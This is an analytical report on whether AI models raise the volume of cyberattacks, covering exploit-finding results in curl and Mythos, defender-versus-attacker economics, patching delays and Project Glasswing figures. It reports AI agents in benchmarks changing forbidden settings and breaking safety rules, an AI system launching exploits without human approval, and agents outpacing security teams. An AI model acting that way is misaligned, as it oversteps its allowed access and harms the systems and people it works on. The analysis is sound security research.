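Trainers can have a model practise on many invented networks, without copying any particular victim's, and reward partial progress, as Brumley's group does with its 16 steps. Researchers who study the upkeep of computer systems have already built this kind of scoring for live work. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks after a running online shop while faults keep arriving. It earns a third of the credit each for linking a fault to its alerts, locating the cause and repairing it, and it loses half its score if it attempts a forbidden operation. The researchers suggest that such measurements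 could also serve as training rewards. *DiagDBench* (2026) supplies 6,940 simulated database faults for training.

Training like this seems to work, at least for diagnosis. ResolveAI, which sells agents for running computer systems, trained a model to find the causes of production alerts. Its press release, Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, says that a single investigation by the model succeeded 6.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 38.8% afterwards, with the incidents and tools unchanged. These are the vendor's own figures. The company fixed every tool to the moment the alert went off, which in effect let the model attempt a live problem repeatedly. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had changed something. For an intruder, the consequences include a security team's reaction, and a model trained against a simulated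 team learns to deal with that simulated team.

Attackers who don't care whom they rob will find it easier to accept the losses. At p = 2% and d = 20%, an agent that attacks 10,000 companies gets into about 930 of them. Under the formula's assumptions, it still makes 50 tries per success, the same as without detection, but it uses up about eleven targets per break-in. The third condition therefore gives fairly weak protection against criminals looking for any badly defended company, but much stronger protection against a spy agency that needs the files of one ministry.

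But the losses aren't always independent. If the firm that monitors the packaging company also monitors two hundred others, it can use one captured exploit to protect them all. An attacker with a zero-day has more to lose than one using a known flaw, because being caught may reveal the vulnerability to the people who can fix it.

Defenders also have to act before the attacker finishes. The d in the formula is therefore the chance that they notice a failure multiplied by the chance that they then respond in time. If they notice 20% of failures but respond in time to only a quarter of those, d is 5%, and the 2% agent's overall chance of success rises from 9% to 29%. *BlueSTAR* cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. Most companies have automated their alerts and routine countermeasures, but analysts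 still decide which alerts are real and how to respond. An analyst who is asleep when the alert arrives won't stop an intruder from reaching a second machine in 27 seconds, but may still prevent the theft.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. On one military-grade network, the attacking agent took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when a defending agent was active. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three, and the attacker took over 45% fewer machines. The defenders also repaired weaknesses before the attacker reached them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of being caught from that of facing a better-secured network.

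One of their results separates response from detection more clearly. A smaller defending model, made by the lead researchers' own company, spotted the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the leading model did. It then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

AISI makes a similar point about Zero Energy. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes its researchers as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team watching. An agent that is bad at hiding might still outpace the team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, says the test is no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of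 Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### System administration as an early sign

Few attackers publish their success rates, so Heelan proposed watching a legal job that poses the same difficulty. Site reliability engineers, or SREs, keep production systems, the ones customers use, running. Like an intruder, they work inside a network they can't fully copy, and some of their mistakes can't be undone, such as deleting the production database, which is Heelan's example. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) lists incidents from 2025 and 2026, including one that its owner wrote up as "How I dropped our production database".

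Heelan's test is whether companies successfully sell agents that automate a site reliability engineer's work using general-purpose models from the leading laboratories. If they do, he thinks the same models can probably automate many tasks inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had automated the job entirely.

By December, agents were doing much of the investigating. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon's Kiro team that diagnosed a failure in under 14 minutes. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its actions, and an engineer makes the final decision. Snowflake, a data company, has an agent that investigates every monitored failure in its data pipelines and proposes a repair in under 16 minutes on average, but a person decides whether to use it. *New Relic Autopilot Kubernetes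 Agent targets complex cluster incidents* (DQ Channels) reports that New Relic's agent writes the repair and engineers run it.

Two companies, NeuBird and ResolveAI, claim more. NeuBird's agent runs on general-purpose models, as Heelan's test requires, and the company says it can install a security fix within seconds. But Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that it works within the customer's "approvals and gates". ResolveAI says that its agent answers the alert itself, closes what it can and calls an engineer only when necessary. This comes closest to Heelan's sign, but the company credits a model trained for the purpose and argues in its announcement that general-purpose models lack the necessary knowledge of each customer's systems. None of these accounts comes from an independent evaluator.

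Independent tests give a reason for the approval steps. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair a broken business application while simulated customers kept using it. The best setup, based on GPT-6 Astra, succeeded about 64% of the time. In 448 of the 1,948 failures across all models, agents changed a setting they weren't allowed to touch. Agents made every necessary change in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of those still failed. About half of the 672 failed because the agent stopped before the service had recovered, and most of the rest failed because it broke a safety rule, often by continuing to make changes.

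Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest helped surprisingly little. The average cost went up 2.3 times, and the success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points, an increase that could be chance. Repairing live systems was therefore not industrialised in Heelan's sense, at least in this test, whereas exploit development was in his own test.

Performance also depends heavily on how many faults an agent faces at once. Tian and colleagues note that agents had resolved up to 78.5% of faults in Clark, Su and colleagues' *SREGym* (2026), an earlier benchmark that presents incidents one at a time. In their own test, about sixty faults arrived within an hour, and no agent repaired more than 2.4% of them before they expired. A simple rule-based program with no language model did as well at repairs as the best agent. The researchers used only cheaper models and deliberately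 chose an extreme workload, so the 2.4% is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra could do under a normal workload.

Heelan's sign has therefore appeared only in part, since agents diagnose problems but people mostly still approve the changes. This is less reassuring about hacking than it sounds, because a criminal with thousands of possible victims can accept an intruder that fails one time in three and sometimes changes the wrong setting, even though a company couldn't accept such an administrator. The intruder also doesn't have to leave the service working, as long as nobody investigates. However, an administrator's agent has the advantage that it is allowed to be there and nobody is trying to remove it.

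The sign also did not appear early. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July moved through its internal systems over a weekend, according to *BlueSTAR*. In November and December, New Relic and NeuBird were still presenting human approval as a feature of their products.

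## The argument that model skill is overstated or is not what limits attacks

Heelan is confident that models can build exploits and doubts only whether they can use them on a live network. Some other sceptics think AI companies have exaggerated how good their models are at hacking. Others accept that the models are good at it, but think criminals were never short of hacking skill. These claims are independent, because a model could be as skilled as its developer says and still cause very few extra attacks.

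### From invented flaws to real ones

Scepticism about AI bug-hunting was well founded until recently. *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, a reply to Ptacek on jericho.blog by a self-described AI sceptic, describes an experiment from a couple of years earlier. The blogger asked ChatGPT to look for a simple, common kind of flaw in a software project. ChatGPT made up every vulnerability it reported, and even some of the files that supposedly contained them.

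Daniel Stenberg saw the same problem as a recipient of vulnerability reports. He leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars and servers. So many people sent him worthless AI-written reports that the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) writes that detailed and mostly accurate reports began arriving in about March 2026, faster than his team could comfortably handle. He writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other recent posts that invented reports had practically disappeared by the autumn, although people had used AI in every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

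Given these results, it is out of date to say, as many did in 2024 and 2025, that models mostly produce plausible nonsense about security. Mayoral-Vilches's 2025 conclusion that no fully autonomous hacking system existed is also out of date since the Hugging Face breach, at least if a system that carries out one intrusion unaided counts as fully autonomous.

As of May 2026, Stenberg still had not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability. The tools found new examples of familiar mistakes. This matters less than it may seem, because most human attackers also exploit familiar mistakes.

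### What Mythos found in curl

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, and said it would not yet release the model to the public. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Sceptics objected that most of the evidence came from the company selling the model.

curl provided an outside check. Someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, explains, his team examined them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation, and the fourth rejected finding was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing".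 He saw no evidence that it found more, or subtler, flaws than earlier AI tools had.

However, the earlier tools had left Mythos little to find. Their reports had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and fuzzers had been testing the code for years before that. The Mythos report described curl as one of the most heavily tested programs of its kind and predicted that the busiest parts would contain no bugs. This was also only a first scan, and models find more when they can run again from different starting points. Stenberg acknowledged that Mythos might do much better on other software.

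Even in curl, many vulnerabilities remained. The next release, in June, fixed a record 18, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* newsletter of 26 June 2026. Six came from AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, and the oldest had been in the code since 2001. In late August, Stenberg reported that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. AISLE then sent him 29 reports, and within days curl had accepted six, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Stanislav Fort, who works for AISLE, presents this as a six-to-zero victory but doesn't say how much computing each side used.

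In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS Scanner service reported a much more serious flaw, curl's first high-severity one since October 2023. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the team would release its next version early because of it. Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses, so the discovery doesn't show that Mythos in particular can find such flaws. But it suggests that the May scan was a poor guide to what AI tools could still find in curl.

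Sceptics have a stronger case when they argue that these flaws are of little use to an attacker. By November, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, but up to the October release it had rated only one of them high severity. The researcher supplied a working demonstration for that one, but Stenberg thinks a real attack would most likely just crash the program, because success depends on details that vary between computers.

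In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the rejections. But Stenberg also says that many flaws found by AI occur only with combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. The number of vulnerabilities found can therefore rise steeply while attackers gain very little.

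### Whether small models can do the same

AISLE also supplied the sceptics' best-known experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found the main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport all cited the test.

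AISLE gave the models a great deal of help. Mythos had searched the operating system's code for flaws, whereas AISLE showed these models only the function that contained the flaw. It also told them what the function was for and that an outsider controlled the length of one input. Fort says the experiment doesn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the flaw after FreeBSD's developers had fixed it. Fort tested six models on both the flawed and fixed versions, three times each, and published the results. The table also includes AISLE's own grades for the models' analysis of a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

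| Model | Found the flaw in the old FreeBSD code | Recognised that the new code was safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will also flag every real vulnerability, so the perfect score in the first column is less impressive than it looks. Only GPT-OSS-120b did well throughout, but it failed an easier exercise that the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed.

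False alarms are a much bigger problem when real flaws are rare, as they are in a whole operating system. The repaired function in this test closely resembles the flawed one, so the error rate is probably lower on ordinary code. But if one function in a thousand is flawed, a model that finds every flaw and wrongly flags only 5% of sound functions still raises about 50 false alarms for each real flaw.

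Fort answers that the surrounding system should filter out the mistakes, and that many cheap models searching everywhere can beat one expensive model that has to guess where to look. AISLE's results on curl give this some support, although they came from a product with its own experts, not from a small model on its own. AISLE's *System Over Model* also reports that small open-weight models did surprisingly well inside the company's scanner at flagging known flaws and ignoring repaired code.

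The best filter is to trigger the flaw and see what happens, which takes some of the skill needed to build an exploit. The small models were less convincing at building exploits. AISLE told them which protections were missing and asked how they would fit an exploit into the limited space available. None found Mythos's solution. Several proposed alternatives, but AISLE never ran them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which is largely sympathetic to the sceptics, also accepts that Mythos may have an advantage in building exploits.

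### Better models or bigger budgets

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. It concludes that Mythos was clearly a large advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. It attributes some people's belief that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally good partly to comparisons with an early version of Mythos, and partly to tests that were too easy to distinguish the two models.

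The case that Mythos is better than older models is weaker for finding flaws. Organisations reported many more serious vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. To find out, researchers would have to give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same previously unscanned code. Epoch AI had no such comparison in June, but thought Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

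This dispute is mostly about how much better Mythos is than other models. If cheaper models can find the same flaws, Anthropic's marketing looks less credible, but more attackers can find those flaws. Stenberg, who was unimpressed by Mythos, also writes that all modern AI models are good at finding security flaws and that anyone with time and some willingness to experiment can now do it.

### Whether criminals lack hacking skill

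The other sceptical claim starts from the point that most hacking still doesn't need advanced vulnerabilities, as jericho.blog's reply to Ptacek argues. Companies hire professional testers to attack them, and these testers regularly take over the server that controls user accounts, using methods that have worked for years. The blogger adds that these tests usually start inside the network and involve Windows systems, which are notoriously easy to attack, so they may not represent intrusions that start from outside.

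Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers breaches up to October 2024, found that 22% began with abused passwords or other credentials, 20% with the exploitation of a vulnerability and 16% with phishing. Those figures exclude employees' mistakes and misuse by insiders. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, ranked exploits first in *M-Trends 2025*. Among its 2024 cases with a known starting point, 33% began with an exploit, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing emails. The two companies see different victims, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither set of percentages separates known flaws from zero-days.

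So attackers often get in without an exploit, but exploits are still an important way in. These figures also come from a time when expert labour was expensive. Attackers who find enough easier ways in have little reason to develop exploits, but they may start using them if a machine can produce them for a few dollars. The current mix of methods is therefore weak evidence about what attackers would do if exploits became cheap.

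A stronger version of the claim is that criminals are limited by what they must do after the break-in. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, argued in *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that bank fraud was limited by the supply of money mules, who were scarcer than stolen passwords. Banks could reverse transfers, so thieves needed these accomplices to accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody could recall. If a criminal business works this way, an AI model that steals twice as many passwords adds almost nothing to its income.

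Ransomware gangs face similar limits. In the packaging company example, the criminals still have to pick a victim that can pay, negotiate with its lawyers, launder the payment and stay out of prison. If they can launder only four ransoms a month, a model that gets them into forty companies instead of ten lets them choose the four richest of the forty, but it doesn't quadruple their income.

Cheap hacking also changes which victims are worth attacking. Suppose each attempt costs C, the chance that it ends in a payment is p, and negotiating and laundering each payment costs L. The gang makes money on average if p(R − L) is greater than C, where R is the ransom. The smallest worthwhile ransom is then

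R = L + C/p

In an invented example, a gang spends $5,000 on each attempt, has a 10% chance of being paid, and spends $10,000 on negotiation and laundering when a victim pays. To make a profit, it needs victims who can pay more than $60,000. If an agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, the threshold falls to $12,000, and many small companies that weren't worth attacking before would become targets. Cheaper hacking alone can't bring the threshold below $10,000, because the gang would still have to pay for negotiation and laundering.

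This is the economic version of Ptacek's point about neglected software. It also weakens one objection to his forecast, that layered defences will keep exploits difficult. According to jericho.blog's post, such defences may protect well-built programs against the most advanced attacks, but they do nothing for a company whose public website has a simple flaw that gives attackers direct access to its customer database.

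Even if hacking skill isn't scarce, hacking still takes time, so speeding it up can increase the number of attacks. Suppose the same few members of a gang handle every stage and spend 30 days on each victim, 10 on hacking and 20 on the rest. If an agent makes the hacking ten times faster, each victim takes 21 days. The gang can then rob about 17 companies a year instead of 12. That 43% increase is far less than tenfold, but still substantial.

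Models may help with the other stages too. Choosing victims, judging stolen documents and negotiating are mostly reading and writing, which language models do well. They are less obviously useful for laundering money, and the criminals who use them still risk prison. But technical change has eased this kind of bottleneck before. Once ransomware gangs could demand cryptocurrency, victims sent the money themselves and no bank could reverse the transfer, which removed much of the need for money mules.

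Most of the banned Claude accounts in Guru and colleagues' study were used to develop tools, so many attackers evidently found technical work worth giving to the model. But they may have used it only for convenience, and people who needed help with laundering may have looked for it elsewhere.

The bottleneck argument applies best to criminals who want money. A spy agency doesn't have to launder money, its staff rarely fear arrest at home, and one of its main needs is skilled people. Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't have to negotiate a ransom. For these attackers, cheap technical skill removes a larger share of the obstacles.

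Some sceptics also point out that the public release of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe, an argument Epoch AI mentioned in June 2026. This could be because bottlenecks other than model skill limit attacks, but it could also be because the public version's safeguards worked or because criminals needed some months to learn to use it.

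## The argument that the same feedback helps defenders more

Defenders use the same models, which may be another reason the release of GPT-5.5 didn't lead to a catastrophe. A software company can run Carlini's two-pass search on its own code before releasing it. If the company finds and fixes a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw against the new version.

The company also starts with better information than an attacker. It has the source code, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the finished program, which is harder to analyse. The company's developers know what the program is supposed to allow, so they can write checks for logic errors that an outsider wouldn't recognise as errors. They also don't have to build an exploit. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the training company PentesterLab, points out that a defender can rewrite code because it looks fragile,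 without finding out whether anyone could have exploited it.

Nyffenegger also thinks defenders have better models, because teams that develop exploits for sale can't send secret work to an outside company and have to run weaker open-weight models on their own machines. This is plausible for those teams but not for attackers in general, since the people behind the 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude.

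Bruce Schneier gives a fuller version of this argument in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026). In his most optimistic scenario, agents scan all software continuously and repair each flaw as they find it. He expects AI to favour defenders in new software, because developers could remove every easily findable flaw before release. He is less sure about software already in use, where the outcome depends on how well models can repair flaws, how quickly customers install the repairs and how many flaws there are to find.

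Schneier suspects that models will be worse at repairing flaws than at finding them, because a repair needs more testing. A single run can show whether an exploit works, but a repair has to stop the exploit without breaking anything else, including features that no test covers. For example, a fix for the packaging company's login gateway must not lock out the sales staff.

DARPA tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the contest that Mayhem won. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair them without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Conditions were good for automatic repair, because the organisers could check each repair by rerunning the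 attack and then the program's own tests. Outside a contest, someone usually still reviews the repair. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written fixes before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

### Whether flaws can run out

Defenders can gain a lasting advantage only if flaws become scarce. For that to happen, the number of findable flaws must be finite, and new code must add fewer flaws than defenders remove.

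Suppose a program has N findable flaws. Each month its developers remove a share r of them, and new code adds a. The number stops changing when additions equal removals, which happens at

N = a / r

In an invented example, a program starts with 1,000 findable flaws. Its developers remove 10% a month and add 20, so the number eventually settles at 200. If AI lets them remove 50% a month, the number settles at 40. But if they also use AI to write five times as much code of the same quality, they add 100 flaws a month and the number settles at 200 again. The flaws never run out, but they may become so rare that finding one costs more than it is worth.

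In April, Schneier thought that AI-written code was generally full of vulnerabilities. He expected it to improve, partly because automatic bug-finding also gives models feedback on how to write secure code. It is hard to check whether the number of vulnerabilities is rising or falling, because a flaw is counted only after someone finds it.

The number of findable flaws also depends on who is looking. In curl, each new tool or repeated search tended to find flaws the others had missed, but almost none of these were serious. One would expect this if serious flaws were becoming scarce in curl while minor ones remained plentiful.

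Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. For example, if two teams each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the total is probably about 200. If only two are the same, the total is closer to 5,000.

There is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws. Developers of OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to distant machines, have seen "a number of cases" in which a researcher independently discovered a flaw that AI tools had already identified, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). This suggests that the supply of findable flaws is limited, at least in well-studied software. But similar tools tend to find the same easy flaws, so an estimate of the total based on this overlap may be too low.

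How much defenders gain from each repair also depends on how many of the same flaws both sides find. If they tend to find the same ones, a repair often takes a flaw away from an attacker, but if they rarely do, defenders could repair thousands of flaws without fixing any that attackers hold. In July 2025, Google said that its agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers were about to use. Bell reports in *Google’s AI agent ‘Big Sleep’ just stopped a cyberattack before it started* that Google's threat intelligence team helped with the search, so the case doesn't show how often defenders would find such a flaw by chance.

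### One flaw may be enough

A common reply is that a defender has to remove every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has 50 findable flaws and its developers have an independent 95% chance of finding each, their chance of finding all 50 is only 8%.

Nyffenegger answers that modern exploits usually chain several flaws together, so a defender can stop an attack by fixing any one of them. Suppose an attack needs a usable flaw in each of four layers of protection. If each layer independently has a 50% chance of containing one, the attack is possible only about 6% of the time. This advantage shrinks when there are fewer layers. A browser has several, but one flaw in the packaging company's gateway was enough to let the criminals in.

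Defenders can also start with the flaws that attackers use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have exploited. Hackaday reports that by mid-November only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 were on it. The list is incomplete, though, and attackers may use a larger share of vulnerabilities as exploits become easier to develop.

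### How a fix helps attackers

Publishing a fix protects the people who install it, but it can also help attackers and may put everyone else in more danger for a while. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare a program's old and new versions, and that the changed lines tend to point to the flaw. A model doing this has much less to read than one searching a whole program for a zero-day. In November 2026, Google reported finding an AI system that made these comparisons and attacked websites that hadn't yet updated, without waiting for human approval.

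Some defenders can't install a fix. After attackers hit French supermarkets in October, Danfoss, which made the refrigeration controllers that failed, said most of them were too old to get fixes, Hindustan Times reports. In November, SonicWall told customers to replace an entire generation of its firewalls. Hospitals may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update, and a program may have no one left to maintain it.

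Even a simple fix can take a long time to reach every machine. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that when Oracle repaired a serious flaw in Java in November, administrators had to replace every installed copy, including those packaged inside other software.

A hypothetical timeline shows what happens when attackers speed up and the packaging company doesn't. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days after a fix was published to build a working exploit, and the company takes 42 days to install the fix.

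| Scenario | Exploit ready | Fix installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 30 | Day 42 | 12 |
| AI speeds up the exploit | Day 1 | Day 42 | 41 |
| The company also installs twice as fast | Day 1 | Day 21 | 20 |
| The company returns to its old level of exposure | Day 1 | Day 13 | 12 |

The company has to install fixes more than three times as fast to be as safe as before. Building an attack in one day is realistic for at least some flaws. Hindustan Times reported that after two flaws in a print-management program became public in August 2026, security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day.

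Once an exploit takes only a day to develop, developing it faster hardly changes the company's exposure. Cutting that day to one minute would add less than a day to the existing 41 days. Almost all of the remaining exposure depends on how quickly the company acts.

The organisation could also restrict access to the gateway until the administrator has a quiet weekend to install the fix, or limit what an intruder could reach from there. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026) that organisations should measure how quickly they contain a threat instead of how quickly they patch.

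### Project Glasswing and the shortage of people

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations took part, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

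Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos had rated as high or critical. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. These results suggest that most of Mythos's serious findings were real, but they don't show how many flaws it missed.

Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The total was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times the baseline in May. The new model may not explain the whole rise, because Glasswing also paid for far more searching. A company that spends ten times as much on searching might find three times as many flaws even with its old model. Even if the new model caused the whole rise, it could mean that developers are using up a limited supply of flaws, or that there were many more flaws than anyone had thought.

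Large companies have fixed huge numbers of flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, and that the company credits AI bug-hunting for the volume. That is nearly 500 fixes a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft's customers still have to test and install them.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have been much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic noted that most projects were still early in the usual 90-day period to fix a flaw.

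That period had ended for the early reports by November, when Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his figures:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public register | 7,349 |
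| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed, but the register probably misses many repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the register listed 202 fixes in September, when Anthropic reported 421 on its dashboard. Maintainers may also have had little time to address the 4,613 entries that Anthropic added after that. Even if the true number of fixes is double the 217 marked in the register, more than nine in ten reported flaws remain open.

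Many of these flaws may not be urgent. Garrity also found that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

Defenders mainly lack people to check and repair the findings. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It now lets maintainers request scans with its OSS Scanner and sort the results themselves, which shifts much of the checking onto them.

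Other institutions have the same problem. Like curl's reward programme, HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty closed because of a backlog of reports, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST no longer fully analyses every vulnerability in its national database.

By contrast, companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product repaired over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code instead of reporting flaws to volunteers. This supports the argument that defenders have an advantage, but mainly for defenders who own the code and can pay someone to repair it.

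### Time to exploit and time to patch

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit flaws range from minus seven to 80 days. Mandiant's average is negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts the days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation, and includes only exploited flaws. The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that O'Brien cites, also counts from disclosure but gives much shorter times.

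CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives patching figures from Verizon's 2026 report, which studied more than 13,000 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) describes a separate estimate from the credit-rating company Moody's.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from fix to exploitation (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
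| Median time from publication to exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in early 2026 |
| Average time from disclosure to exploitation (Zero Day Clock) | One week in 2025 | One day in 2026 |
| Median time to patch a known exploited flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days in 2024 | 43 days in 2025 |
| Median time to patch a known exploited flaw (Moody's) | No figure | 87 days, from February 2026 data |

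The rows aren't directly comparable, because they cover different flaws and measure time from different starting points. But each series that has an earlier figure has moved in the attackers' favour. Verizon also found that 31% of breaches with a known starting point in the year to October 2025 began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% the year before, making this the most common way in. The slowdown in patching began before Mythos, since all the patching data predate it.

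Defenders took longer to fix flaws even though they were fixing more of them. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Organisations closed more flaws in 2025 than in any previous year, but the number of affected installations had grown almost eightfold in four years. As a result, 35% of affected installations were still unpatched four weeks after CISA had listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. Abbasi argues that only automation can close the gap, though Qualys sells tools for automating this work.

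Attackers had not yet exploited most of the new flaws by the summer of 2026. Garrity found that published vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, but those newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Evidence of exploitation often takes months to appear, so the exploitation figures will probably rise.

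Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports later figures from Google, in which disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. Exploited zero-days reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. If exploits have started to keep pace with disclosures, Garrity's more reassuring findings for early 2026 may be out of date.

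### Data that would show who is gaining

Researchers would have to track the same flaws on the same machines to measure directly whether attackers or defenders are gaining. For each flaw with a patch, they could record when the first working exploit appeared, then add up the number of machines still unpatched on each following day. A lower total for newer flaws would mean that defenders were gaining, even if exploits kept appearing sooner.

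Repeated searches could show whether flaws are running out. Researchers would search successive releases of a program with the same model and the same budget, and record when each flaw entered the code. If they found fewer serious flaws each time, and most of those were recent, that would suggest developers were running out of old flaws to fix. Researchers would then repeat the search with a stronger model. If it found many more old flaws, the earlier decline would have reflected the weaker model's limits.

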